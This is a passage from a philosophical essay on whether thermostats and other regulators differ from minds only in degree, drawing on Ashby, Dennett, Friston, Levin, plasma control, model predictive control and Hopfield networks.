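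So far the homeostat is four strongly linked regulators. Ashby then added a stepping switch to each unit. Each switch has 25 positions, which set the direction and strength of the incoming currents to values he took from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swings more than about 45° from the centre, its switch moves from position to position until the magnet comes back. The four switches together allow 25⁴ = 390,625 settings.

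Ashby compared the homeostat with an autopilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round. When the plane rolls slightly to the right, the autopilot rolls it further to the right and never corrects it. A homeostat connected the same way would also increase the roll, but only until the roll became large enough to start its switches, which would then move until they reached a setting that levelled the plane. Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable.

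Ashby's homeostat coped with complications that nobody had thought of when he built it. When he joined two of its magnets with a glass fibre, so that they had to move together, the system became unstable and the switches moved to a setting that worked. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new setting worked only with the fibre in place. He could also train the machine. He pushed one magnet, and whenever a second magnet moved the same way, he "punished" the machine by forcing a third to an extreme position. After two punishments the second magnet moved the opposite way, and it did so again in later tests.

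This is far more than a thermostat can do, and the extra ability comes from the second loop, which acts on the connections of the first. It doesn't come from the number of variables, since Ashby points out that the machine is still ultrastable with only one unit in use. Nikolić (2014) builds a general theory on this distinction in *Practopoiesis*. He argues that a thermostat adapts at one level, by acting on its surroundings, and that more controllers of the same kind make behaviour richer without adding a level. On his theory, the number of levels limits how far a system can adapt, even if it has unlimited variety at each level.

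The homeostat still cannot use the fact that a setting worked before, as a demonstration with a single unit shows. The magnet was stable at the start. Ashby reversed the connection, the magnet swung away, and the next switch position brought it back. Then he reversed the connection again, which restored the original wiring. The switch's starting position had worked with that wiring, but the switch moved on through three positions that failed before reaching a fourth that worked. In Ashby's definition of trial and error, each new trial is different from the one before but no better.

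A person in the same situation could remember the earlier setting or work out that two reversals cancel. When a setting fails in the homeostat, the only effect is that a switch moves. The homeostat also doesn't weigh one magnet's deviation against another's. That comparison matters to the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who ties feeling to the ranking of several needs.

### How many responses a regulator needs

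Ashby also gave the best reason to expect regulation and complexity to go together. His law of requisite variety sets a limit on what a regulator can do with a given number of responses.

Suppose the weather makes a greenhouse anything from 0 to 7 degrees too warm, in whole degrees. The regulator can either leave the vent shut or open it, which lowers the temperature by exactly 4 degrees. If the vent always stays shut, the eight disturbances lead to eight different temperatures. The best policy is to open it whenever the excess is 4 degrees or more. An excess of 4, 5, 6 or 7 then becomes 0, 1, 2 or 3, and smaller excesses stay as they were, so four different temperatures remain possible.

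No cleverer policy can leave fewer. With the vent shut, each disturbance leads to a different temperature, and the same is true with the vent open. Any given temperature can therefore come from at most two of the disturbances, one for each response, so eight disturbances must leave at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes, provided that no response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction:

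V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

V_D, V_R and V_O are the variety of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes. In the greenhouse they are 3, 1 and 2 bits. A regulator would need eight responses to keep the greenhouse at the same temperature under every disturbance. In Ashby's phrase, only "variety can destroy variety". He stresses that this limit follows from how the table can be filled in, so no new circuit or material will remove it.

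A room thermostat can cope with endless kinds of weather using only "on" and "off", partly because it acts many times. Sixty on-or-off settings in an hour make 2⁶⁰ possible sequences. Its task is also easier because any temperature between 19.5 and 20.5 °C will do, and the walls of the house smooth out many differences in the weather before they reach the sensor.

The law supports the defender up to a point. An animal that meets many kinds of trouble needs many responses, so good regulators in a varied world will tend to be complicated. But the law doesn't specify how a regulator picks its response. A card on the greenhouse wall listing a response to each of the eight disturbances would satisfy the law, though nobody would say that the card reasons.

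### What a steady variable can carry

A worse problem for building thinking out of regulation is that holding a variable constant removes the information it could carry. A variable with n equally likely values carries log₂ n bits of information. If a greenhouse is always at exactly 20 °C, n is 1, so its thermometer carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits and gives no information about the weather, the season, or anything else. Four light switches can be set in sixteen ways, so they can store log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

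If a regulator fixes a hundred temperatures, each at its own set point, they carry no more information than one fixed temperature does, because the pattern they form is always the same. Their effective dimension is also undefined, because every λ is zero and the formula gives 0/0. By contrast, a ten-digit telephone number in someone's memory carries about 33 bits if all numbers are equally likely, because it could have been any of ten billion numbers.

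When a theorist says that cognition maintains a many-dimensional pattern, "maintains" should mean "retains." If the mind regulated its contents the way a thermostat regulates a room's temperature, it would return to the same thought after every disturbance.

The defender can correctly reply that regulation moves information about the surroundings into the regulator's actions rather than destroying it. On a cold night the heater runs longer, so the gas bill reflects the cold much more than the living room thermometer does. The regulator's actions are therefore a better place to look for something like thought than the variable it keeps steady. But as with the networked thermostat, the reasoning is still done by the person who reads the bill.

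Retention on its own doesn't save the reply either. A wall with a hundred light switches on it can retain any of 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, with an effective dimension of 100 if people flip the switches independently. It is no closer to thinking than one switch is. (How well patterns with many parts survive noise is a separate question.)

### Dennett's improved thermostat

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a much better argument for treating the difference as one of degree. He holds that a believer is any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A thermostat barely qualifies, and a lectern doesn't, because saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already know.

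Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, for instance that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but then notes that it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, connected to other inputs and outputs, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So we should say at most that it believes some A is too F, without saying what A and F are.

He then gives the device an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is. He gives it some knowledge of geography, so that it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. The device also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping.

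Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do. For example, a water tank has no shivering occupants, and weather stripping doesn't help a train maintain its speed. Once we can't think of anywhere else the device would work, Dennett says, we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. He adds that this settles the interpretation only in practice, because another is always possible in principle. He sees "no magic moment" in the progression from a simple thermostat to a system that really represents its world.

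Dennett's argument is persuasive as an account of content, meaning what a state is about. It would be odd to insist that adding an eye gave the thermostat beliefs about heat and adding an ear did not. But a gradual change from one thing to another doesn't show that the first already has a little of what the last has. Day turns into night gradually, yet it isn't slightly night at noon. Dennett himself says that the differences are of degree, but so great that understanding a thermostat helps very little in understanding a person.

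His argument also doesn't support the claim that minds regulate more variables. The improved thermostat still keeps one room at one temperature, but has more ways to detect that temperature and more ways to adjust it.

Whether a thermostat gains access cognition depends on what we add to it. A simpler version could have a thermometer, a shiver detector and a calendar, each wired to the heater, which comes on when any two of them signal. Nobody could use this device to run a water tank, so its states are about something more specific than a plain thermostat's. But the shiver detector's signal is used only to help turn on the heater.

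Dennett's own version does better because it includes reasoning. He says the additions give the device's states more occasions to follow from other states and to serve as premises for further reasoning. That is very nearly Block's first clause. Such a device could well have some degree of access, but this would be because it can draw conclusions, and having many sensors doesn't guarantee that ability.

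Dennett gives the defender one more reply. He points out that a small increase in what a system has to deal with, say ten per cent more inputs or words, tends to multiply the complexity of the design by orders of magnitude. A machine that stored a separate response for every situation would soon be impossibly large. The brain is finite and fast, so it must have some compact way of representing things that it can extend almost without limit. If this is right, the number of variables would matter because enough variety would force a system to organise itself differently. This seems the most promising form of the reply, but it rests on an empirical claim about how much a system can control before it needs anything like reasoning.

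### Ninety-two measurements and nineteen coils

Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) describes a tokamak as a doughnut-shaped vacuum chamber surrounded by magnetic coils. The magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. The plasma is unstable and must not touch the walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network to control the plasma in a Swiss tokamak called TCV.

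The network receives 92 measurements: 34 of magnetic flux from wire loops, 38 of the local field from probes, 19 of the currents in the coils, and one of the difference in current between two of the coils. It also receives targets, such as 32 points that mark the outline the plasma should have. Ten thousand times a second, it turns all this into a voltage for each of the 19 coils.

The usual design is closer to the hundred rooms. It has separate controllers for the plasma's vertical position, radial position and current, each with one input and one output. Engineers have to design these controllers so that they don't interfere with one another, and most systems add another loop for the plasma's shape. Degrave and colleagues replaced these controllers with a single network in which any measurement can affect any coil. In a test of the basic manoeuvres, the typical error in the plasma's outline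 was 0.75 cm, in a vessel about half a metre wide. In another experiment, the network kept two separate plasmas in the chamber for the whole 200 milliseconds planned.

The effective dimension must be lower than 92 because neighbouring probes measure similar fields, but it is well above one because the operators can change the plasma's position, current, height and shape separately. The parts are also thoroughly connected. If regulating a rich, connected pattern were enough for access cognition, this network should have it.

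Controlling more variables doesn't make the difference. The network that controls the plasma has no memory, so its output depends only on the present measurements and targets, and it cannot compare the plasma now with the plasma five milliseconds ago. People choose the targets beforehand, and every output is a voltage. An odd reading from one probe can change what the coils do, but it can't lead the network to warn an operator, suspect the probe or postpone the experiment.

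One of the results looks more like reasoning, but it came from a search during training. When the researchers asked only for a steady position and current, the controller made the plasma rounder, which removes the vertical instability, although nobody had told it to. An engineer who did the same would probably have thought it through. Here, an algorithm found the solution in a simulator by trying out actions and adjusting the controller's network according to how well they worked. The algorithm also used a larger second network, which had memory, unlike the controller, and estimated future success. Only the smaller network ran on the tokamak. It benefits from the search as a thermostat benefits from an engineer's choice of switching points.

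The plasma example shows that a system can control many connected variables, faster and more accurately than a person could, without being able to reason about any of them. It doesn't refute Dennett's point about combinatorial explosion, because a plasma is a narrow subject and he was thinking of creatures that can learn new vocabularies and theories.

### Most of the brain's neurons

The human cerebellum is a similar case. It helps coordinate movement and contains most of the brain's neurons, yet a few people grow up with little or no cerebellum. They tend to walk and speak late, their movements are unsteady, and many have some difficulty with thinking. But they are awake, hold conversations, and can say what they see and how they feel. If the number of interacting parts were what mattered, we would expect them to lack most of their mental abilities.

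A case of damage in adult life supports the same conclusion. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a patient who could no longer steer a glass of water to his mouth when asked, but who could still understand the request and try to carry it out.

Someone without a cerebellum can reason and report despite lacking most of the neurons that a human brain normally has. This is limited evidence, because the number of neurons is not the effective dimension of their activity. Such a person still has billions of neurons elsewhere, so the case doesn't show that a brain could think with ten neurons. It also doesn't settle whether the cerebellum has experience of its own that it can't report, a possibility that will seem less strange to someone like Chalmers, who doubts that experience needs much complexity.

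A common explanation is the difference in wiring. The cerebellum consists largely of small circuits of the same design that work in parallel and have few connections with one another, whereas the cortex has many connections between distant regions. If that explanation is right, the cerebellum is a biological case similar to the hundred rooms.

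## Whether reach in time and space makes the difference

The second half of the difference-of-degree reply is about reach. A thermostat responds to the present temperature at one spot on a wall. Someone who saves for retirement acts today for a life thirty years away, perhaps in another country. On this view, both keep something on target, and the saver's target is just much further away.

Kelkar (2021), in *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, proposes that thinking regulates "cognitive homeostatic variables" much as the body regulates its temperature. Such a variable can last a lifetime, as with a career goal, or a moment, as with raising a hand. Kelkar argues that even someone who ignores her hunger in order to fast is regulating, because she puts a higher variable ahead of a lower one.

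Part of this is true by definition. Kelkar uses "homeostasis" broadly, to include learned anticipation, moving targets and long-term flourishing, and he counts finishing a thought as reaching a target. We can describe any goal as a difference that someone wants to reduce, so the description fits anything people do on purpose. We can't learn from it whether a thermostat would begin to think if its reach were longer. We would need a way to measure reach, and then a device that has a lot of it.

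### The cognitive light cone

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, the biologist Michael Levin (2019) proposes measuring a system's reach by its cognitive boundary, which he defines as the most distant events, in time and space, that the system can measure and tries to regulate. He draws this as a diagram with time running upwards and the three dimensions of space combined into the horizontal axis. The system sits in the middle, with its memory extending below it and its anticipation above, and the width shows how far away it can sense and act. Levin calls the enclosed region a cognitive light cone, a name that recalls the space-time diagrams of relativity.

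A tick has a tiny cone because it senses only what is next to it and has little memory or foresight. A dog remembers a good deal but can't be made to care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. People can remember across most of a century, plan for decades ahead and, in a few cases, worry about the death of the Sun.

The cone measures the reach of a system's goals. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, a later paper on the same idea, distinguishes the cone from the range of states the system could physically enter. Physical side effects don't enlarge the cone either. Some of the carbon dioxide from a gas heater stays in the air for centuries and spreads around the planet, but the heater's thermostat does nothing to control that carbon dioxide.

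A thermostat's cone is therefore about as wide as the room. If the room takes an hour to cool, the single bit the thermostat retains between its two limits can record an event nearly an hour old. The cone barely extends into the future. The set point describes a temperature that the room may not have reached yet, but nothing in the device represents when the room will reach it.

### How a bacterium finds food

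The bacterium *E. coli* is too small to detect a difference in concentration between one end of its body and the other, and it cannot steer. It can only swim ahead (a "run") or spin round to a random new direction (a "tumble"). Antikythera's *Survival*, a chapter on intelligence in simple organisms, describes how Howard Berg and his colleagues showed in the 1970s that these two movements are enough for it to find food. The cell tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising and more often while it is falling, so on average it drifts towards food, a behaviour called chemotaxis.

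To find food, *E. coli* must compare the present with the recent past. Food molecules reach the cell's receptors one at a time, so the cell can estimate a concentration only by counting arrivals over some period. If, hypothetically, an average of 100 molecules arrive each second, a one-second count will typically be off by about 10, or 10 per cent, because random arrivals typically vary by the square root of their number. A four-second count averages 400 and will typically be off by about 20, or 5 per cent, so the cell can detect smaller changes. But the cell swims as it counts, so the earliest arrivals come from water it has already left. *E. coli* compares concentrations over a few seconds, which is a compromise between accuracy and being up to date.

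Levin treats chemotaxis as an early case of using memory to anticipate, because a rising count suggests more food ahead. The bacterium's memory is far shorter than the thermostat's hour-long memory, but the bacterium has the advantage because it uses its memory to detect a trend. An engineer could give a thermostat the same ability by making it measure how fast the room is cooling and switch the heater on early when the temperature is falling quickly. The improved thermostat would remember for longer than the bacterium and anticipate further ahead, but its readings would still only control a heater.

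### Long reach without access

In a more striking case from Levin's own work in developmental biology, experimenters moved the parts of a tadpole's face into the wrong positions. The eyes and jaws travelled along paths they never normally take, and mostly stopped when they had formed an ordinary frog's face. A salamander that loses a leg grows a new one, and the growth stops when the leg is complete. Human tissues repair and maintain organs for up to a hundred years, much longer than most of their cells live.

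By Levin's measure, this is an enormous reach for a group of cells, but he thinks it can shrink. Cancer cells lose electrical contact with their neighbours and go back to multiplying independently, and Levin describes their time horizon as falling from decades to about a year. In tadpoles, his group turned normal pigment cells into spreading, cancer-like ones by changing the voltage of certain other cells, without altering any genes.

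Levin calls tissue repair a basic kind of cognition but says almost nothing about consciousness. Tissue repair clearly isn't access cognition. Someone with a cut cannot say how far it has healed without looking. Her skin cells use the pattern that guides them only to build and mend skin, and she cannot use it as a premise in an argument.

Conversely, some people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming new memories, forget new events within minutes and have trouble imagining their own future, so their reach is much shorter than it was. They can still describe what is in front of them, draw conclusions from it and decide what to do about it. If access grew with reach, we would expect them to have lost much of that ability too.

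Levin's general reason for preferring a continuous scale is that every capacity evolved from simpler ones. That is a good reason to look for precursors of access in simple organisms. But reach may be the wrong scale, since a capacity can evolve gradually through changes in something other than reach.

### Acting before anything has gone wrong

One such change is from reacting to needs to anticipating them, which is called allostasis. According to Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Sterling and Eyer introduced the term in 1988, defining it as "stability through change", because they thought the usual account of homeostasis made the body seem too reactive. Pavlov had already found that the stomach and pancreas release enzymes before food arrives. Similarly, when an animal sees a predator, its body gets ready to run or fight before anything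 has disturbed its internal conditions.

In an allostatic system, a higher circuit often changes the set point to suit the time of day or the situation, while a lower loop still corrects deviations from it. A household thermostat with a timer that raises the setting at six in the morning is a crude version of this.

Corcoran and his co-authors illustrate allostasis with an imaginary single-celled creature. It lives in a fluid that thickens as it cools at night, so swimming after dark uses more energy. If the creature has an internal clock, it can do the chemistry that needs the most energy during the warm hours. It keeps to this timetable even on an unusually cold morning, when waiting would be better. The timetable still works well on average, because a creature that responded to every chill could not tell a lasting change from a passing one.

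The clock lets the creature prepare up to a day ahead, and a similar mechanism can reach much further. A horse grows its winter coat in response to shortening days, weeks before it needs one, but nobody thinks the horse has made a plan. Both mechanisms prepare only for what usually happens. If someone took the imaginary creature from a European winter to an Australian summer, it would have to adjust slowly, because it cannot try out a different timetable in advance.

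Allostasis lies between correcting a present error and choosing among possible futures. The neuroscientist Karl Friston thinks mind begins with the ability to choose.

### Temporal thickness

Friston holds that living things persist by avoiding states that are improbable for them. He measures improbability by surprise, meaning the negative logarithm of a state's probability rather than the feeling. Suppose an animal is hungry 1 per cent of the time and fed the other 99 per cent. The surprise of being hungry is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and the surprise of being fed is about 0.01.

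A reflex can reduce surprise that is already there, by making the animal eat when it is hungry. An animal that plans has to work out the surprise it can expect from each of its options. If foraging today leaves a 5 per cent chance of hunger tomorrow and resting leaves a 50 per cent chance, the expected values are

foraging: 0.05 × 4.6 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.24

resting: 0.5 × 4.6 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 2.3

so the animal should forage, even though it isn't hungry now. (Friston's full calculation also favours actions that provide information, such as turning on the light in a dark room.)

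To make this comparison, the animal needs a model of what would follow from actions it has not taken. Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, calls this "temporal thickness or counterfactual depth" and proposes that mind arises when a system's self-maintenance has it. He contrasts a virus, which responds adaptively but has no model of its own future, with a vegan, who can simulate several futures and select among them without living through each one. Friston regards natural selection as a form of inference, but it also lacks counterfactual depth because it selects among organisms that actually exist.

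This is a reasonable account of planning, but Friston's argument that it is also an account of consciousness has a gap. He finds it plausible to call such systems conscious because they have beliefs about what it is like to act. But he defines a belief, in his glossary, as a probability distribution. A machine can store a probability for each result of each action, and that doesn't settle whether there is anything it is like to be the machine. Friston writes that the usefulness of his distinction remains to be seen.

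Corcoran and his co-authors make a narrower claim, about cognition rather than experience. They argue that an organism has cognition only if it can detach itself from the present and evaluate counterfactual possibilities, meaning what would happen if it acted differently or the world were different. In another version of their example, sunlight can dry up the creature's food. The creature simulates its options in a sunny world and in a shady one. If its surroundings are probably sunny, it stays in the shade and puts up with a small drop in food, because a tumble might carry it into the light. It can also act just to find out which world it is in.

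They present this ability as a boundary between kinds of system, and so reject the difference-of-degree reply. But they concede that a single scale would be the better description if advanced cognition turns out to emerge simply as allostasis becomes more powerful. As a test for access, their boundary has one clear advantage over Levin's measure, which is that it excludes the horse's coat, which has a reach of months but involves no comparison of alternatives.

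### Whether every regulator contains a model

A defender of the thermostat could reply that it must already contain a model, because every good regulator does. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in 1970 under a title close to that claim. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem is that, among regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest must be a "homomorphic image" of the system it regulates. Here that means each state of the system has one matching action, though several states may share an action.

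In the greenhouse with one vent, the best policy was to open the vent at an excess of 4 degrees or more, which left four possible outcomes, from 0 to 3 degrees too warm. If the gardener instead tossed a coin whenever the excess was 5, half of those tosses would leave the greenhouse 5 degrees too warm, adding a fifth outcome and making the result less predictable. If two actions in the same state gave the same outcome, tossing a coin between them would do no harm, but it would add needless complexity. So the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state.

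In the theorem, a model is that matching of actions to states. For the greenhouse, it amounts to a card that lists "shut" for 0 to 3 and "open" for 4 to 7. The card doesn't include how fast the greenhouse warms up or what would happen if someone broke a pane. The theorem also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) judges its premises highly unlikely to hold in practice. A room thermostat doesn't fit the conclusion neatly, because between its two limits the room's temperature alone doesn't determine the action.

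*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) describes the thermostat as a model, coupled to a thermometer, that returns the room to the set temperature. This description is acceptable as long as "model" means only that the thermostat matches its actions to temperatures.

The internal model principle is a separate result from control engineering. If a controller removes an error completely, and keeps doing so when the properties of the controlled system change slightly, it must contain something that can generate the same pattern as the disturbance it cancels.

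Suppose it is 0 °C outside and a house cools each hour by a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. The heater adds 0.9 degrees an hour for each degree the house is below 20 °C. The house settles at 18 °C, where it loses 1.8 degrees an hour and the heater adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A stronger heater would reduce the 2-degree gap but never remove it, because the heater adds no heat when there is no gap.

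The usual remedy is to add heat in proportion to a running total of past errors. The total grows while the house is too cold. When the house reaches 20 °C, the error is zero and the total stops growing. The heat added in proportion to it then replaces the 2 degrees an hour that the house loses at that temperature. The controller has a model of a constant heat loss in the sense that it contains a quantity that stays constant when the error is zero. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls every day, it would need something that oscillates once a day.

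The principle doesn't apply to an ordinary thermostat, which never removes its error and lets the room swing between two limits. Where it does apply, the model may be a single number. That number would be the same on a cold night with the windows shut as on a milder night with one open, and the controller could not use it to predict what would happen if someone shut the window.

Later theorems drop some of the restrictions. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) compares the shortest program that could reproduce a system's output with and without the regulator. The more the regulator shortens that program, the more the result favours explanations in which the regulator and the world share information. But a regulator can share a good deal of information with the world, as a key does with its lock, without that information being in a form that anything can reason with.

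*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci, 2025) replaces Conant and Ashby's assumptions with ones that suit an agent with limited senses. It proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The observer interprets each state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can occur alongside it while regulation is working. Whether the heater was on or off, the observer would ascribe the same belief to an ideal room thermostat, that the room is between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. The paper stresses that the theorem shows only that this interpretation is possible. The theorem supports McCarthy's practice of ascribing beliefs to thermostats, but it doesn't show that a thermostat contains a model that could answer a question about a room with the heater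 off.

### A building controller that looks a day ahead

An engineer can put such a model in. In model predictive control, a computer repeatedly simulates the system it controls, compares possible plans, and carries out only the first step of the best one. Suppose a computer controls the heating in an office block. Every hour it receives a weather forecast for the next 24 hours and predicts the indoor temperature with the equation

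T_next = T + 0.05(F − T) + 3h

T is the indoor temperature, F is the forecast outdoor temperature, and h is 1 if the heating is on for that hour and 0 if it is off. The office must reach at least 18 °C by eight in the morning, at the lowest cost.

At four o'clock it is 14 °C inside, and the forecast is for 0 °C outside. The controller's simulation predicts that the office will reach 22.5 °C by eight if the heating starts now and stays on, 20.0 °C if it starts at five, and only 17.3 °C if it starts at six. Starting at five uses the least energy of the plans that get the office warm enough, so the controller leaves the heating off for an hour. At five it is 13.3 °C inside, and a new forecast gives 8 °C outside. The controller runs the simulation again and finds that starting at six will now give 18.4 °C, so it waits another hour.

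This controller does much of what the proposals in this section require. It acts on events a day ahead, using forecasts that depend on measurements from across a continent. It is allostatic, because it heats the building before anyone needs the heat. It also evaluates plans that it never carries out. Friston describes the relevant kind of system as one that can simulate several futures under different actions and select the action with the least surprising outcome. This is a fair description of the controller if we treat a cold office as the surprising outcome.

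Friston could reply that the controller maintains an office, not itself. That difference is real, but it doesn't concern reach or counterfactuals. Corcoran and his co-authors might ask for a system that copes with uncertainty about which world it is in. An engineer could build that by having the controller test each plan against several forecasts and run the heating briefly at night to measure how quickly the building warms up.

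The controller does better than a thermostat on Block's test of access. It leaves the heating off at four o'clock because of what it predicts would happen otherwise, and we can fairly call this a limited kind of rational control. But it uses its predictions only to rank heating plans. If the forecast changes to −12 °C, a caretaker who hears it can conclude that the pipes in the unheated garage may freeze, that the steps need salt, and that the elderly tenant next door may need help. If she remembers that tomorrow is a public holiday, she can also ask whether to heat the office at all. The controller has the same forecast and a better model of the building, but it can't draw any of these conclusions.

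So the controller cannot freely use its information as a premise outside the one task its designer gave it. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* ranks systems by what it takes to change their behaviour, which shows the same limitation. We have to rewire a clock, but we can change a simple regulator's set point, train an animal, or persuade a person with a good argument. The controller responds to a new forecast or target temperature, but no argument about the holiday would affect it unless someone had already given it a calendar and a rule for using one.

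A defender could add the calendar, the pipes, the steps and the neighbour. With enough additions, and some general way of combining them, the controller might gain access to its forecasts. But those additions would give the information more uses without extending its reach. Looking a year ahead instead of a day would raise the number of possible hourly on-off heating plans from 2²⁴ to 2⁸⁷⁶⁰, but the controller would still use its forecasts only to plan heating.

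## What noise does to a regulated variable and to a stored pattern

A defender who no longer relies on the number of variables or on reach can still appeal to fragility. A thermostat undoes the effect of an open window, but a person repeating a telephone number to herself can lose it for good when a friend asks her the time. On this proposal, a thought differs from a room's temperature because it is a delicate pattern that takes constant work to keep.

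A state is fragile in one sense if noise easily pushes it away from where it was. Noise here means random disturbance of a system's sensors, internal states or surroundings. A system is fragile in a second sense if it breaks when a single part fails. Living things are fragile in a third sense, called precariousness, because they cease to exist if they stop maintaining themselves. Precariousness matters to theories that derive feeling from bodily regulation, but it has little to do with losing a telephone number from memory. Noise and failing parts can both cause that loss, and we can calculate what makes a system vulnerable to each.

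### A heated room and a tank of water

Suppose a room has a heater and a cooler that respond in proportion to the error, as in the example of the two neighbouring rooms. Suppose also that a water tank is so well insulated that its temperature has no tendency to rise or fall. Someone uses the tank as a memory, heating the water to 37 °C to record the number 37 and reading the temperature later. Small random gains and losses of heat disturb both the room and the tank.

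The room's temperature x follows the equation

dx = −k(x − s)dt + σdW

Here dx is the change in temperature over a very short time dt, and s is the set point, so x − s is the error. The constant k is the strength of the restoring force, which pushes the temperature back toward s. With k = 0.5 per hour, a room that is 2 °C too cold starts to warm at 1 °C an hour. The term dW is a random push with a mean of zero and a variance of dt, and σ sets the size of the pushes. If σ is 0.5 °C per square-root hour, the pushes alone would typically move the temperature by 0.5 °C in an hour. In four hours they would typically move it by 1 °C rather than 2 °C, because independent pushes partly cancel.

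Mathematicians call this an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) contrasts it with simple Brownian motion, which has no restoring force and drifts indefinitely.

To find how far the room strays, let V be the variance of its temperature around the set point. In a time dt, the restoring force shrinks every deviation by a fraction k dt, and so shrinks its square by about 2k dt. Meanwhile the random pushes add σ²dt. Therefore

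dV/dt = −2kV + σ²

The variance stops changing when the two terms cancel, at V = σ²/2k. With the numbers above, V = 0.25/1 = 0.25, so the typical deviation is √0.25 = 0.5 °C and does not grow over time.

For the tank, k is zero, so the equation becomes dV/dt = σ² and V = σ²t, where V is now the variance around the tank's starting temperature. After 100 hours the variance is 0.25 × 100 = 25, and the typical error is 5 °C. Someone who reads 42 °C can't tell whether the tank started at 37, 42 or 45 °C.

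The difference takes time to appear. An hour after both start at the right temperature, the typical error is 0.4 °C in the room and 0.5 °C in the tank. But even a weak restoring force eventually stops the typical error from growing. *Modeling cell size regulation* (2018), which treats the size of a growing and dividing cell in a similar way, notes that the variance is finite for any k above zero and diverges when k is zero.

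A real tank would also cool towards the temperature of its surroundings. This is a restoring force too, but towards the wrong value, and it would gradually erase the number.

The room's advantage depends on its set point staying fixed. *Network dynamical stability analysis reveals key "mallostatic" natural variables that erode homeostasis* (2023) applies a version of the same equation to health biomarkers whose equilibrium moves with age. A thermostat stores its set point but does not regulate it. If a child turns the dial from 20 to 25 °C, the thermostat will hold the room at 25 °C. Only the stiffness of the dial protects the setting, so even a simple regulator depends on a stored value.

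### When the restoring force weakens

If strain reduces a regulator's k to a quarter of its value, the variance σ²/2k quadruples and the typical deviation doubles, even though the disturbances are no stronger.

Living things under stress show a similar rise in variance. *Dynamic and Thermodynamic Models of Adaptation* (Gorban, Tyukina and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than thirty years of measurements on groups of organisms facing similar hardships. Differences between individuals and correlations between their physiological variables usually both increase before the obvious symptoms of a crisis appear. The earliest data come from a comparison of eight blood fats in healthy newborns in a city in the Far North and in temperate Siberia. A weaker restoring force is only one possible explanation. Gorban and colleagues discuss several theories and find none completely satisfactory.

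Stress lowers the effective dimension because it raises correlations. Suppose eight variables each have a variance of 1. If they are uncorrelated, their effective dimension is 8. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, one direction has a variance of 4.5 and the other seven have 0.5 each, and the formula gives 8²/22, or about 2.9. The same effect appears in trees and grasses, so it can't be a sign that stressed organisms think less.

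### Stores that correct their own errors

A stored variable can be robust too, like the position of a light switch, which can stay where someone left it for decades. The tank is a bad way to store a number, so it doesn't show that stored variables are generally more fragile than regulated ones.

The spring in a light switch pushes the lever towards whichever end is nearer, so a small knock moves it slightly and then it goes back. To flip the switch, a knock has to carry the lever over the midpoint. In a simple model of such a store, the rate at which noise flips it is about

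r = r₀e^(−B/D)

where r₀ is how often noise jolts the lever, B is the energy needed to get over the midpoint (the barrier), and D is the strength of the noise in the same units. Suppose there is one jolt per second. With a barrier ten times the strength of the noise, the switch flips by accident about every six hours. If the barrier is twice as high, it flips about every fifteen years, and if we double it again, every seven billion years.

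A switch of this kind both regulates its position and retains a setting. It has two set points instead of one, and it returns to whichever one the last user chose. Computers store numbers this way. *Basic mechanisms for graded persistent activity* notes that they gain much of their robustness to noise by approximating continuous quantities with discrete ones. Seven light switches in place of the water tank could record any whole number from 0 to 127, and if they were set to 37, they would still record 37 after 100 hours.

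Groups of neurons can also act as switches. According to *Computational principles of memory* (Chaudhuri and Fiete, 2016), a single neuron's membrane voltage decays within milliseconds or tens of milliseconds, whereas short-term memory has to last for tens of seconds or more. But neurons that excite one another can make up for the decay and stay active after the stimulus ends. If the mutual excitation is strong, the group has two stable states, one active and one quiet. When the noise in each neuron is independent, the probability of an accidental switch between these states falls exponentially with the number of neurons in the group.

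### Recovering a pattern from a damaged copy

The defender might say that this works for a single bit but a thought has many parts. In the 1980s the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores and repairs patterns with many parts. Each unit has the value +1 or −1. To store a pattern, the network gives two units a positive connection if their values in the pattern are the same and a negative one if they differ. Afterwards, each unit adds up the signals from the others and takes the sign of the total as its new value.

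Suppose ten units store one pattern, and noise reverses two of them. A unit that is still correct receives seven signals that favour its correct value and two that oppose it. A reversed unit receives eight that favour the correct value and one that opposes it. If all the units update together, they are all correct after a single step. But if noise reverses six of the ten, the majority is wrong and the network settles on the exact opposite of the pattern.

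Chaudhuri and Fiete report that a network of N neurons can store about N arbitrary patterns, or a fraction of that with Hopfield's learning rule. Once this simple kind of network is full, learning another pattern abruptly destroys all the old ones. Storing more patterns also makes them easier to confuse, because they lie closer together.

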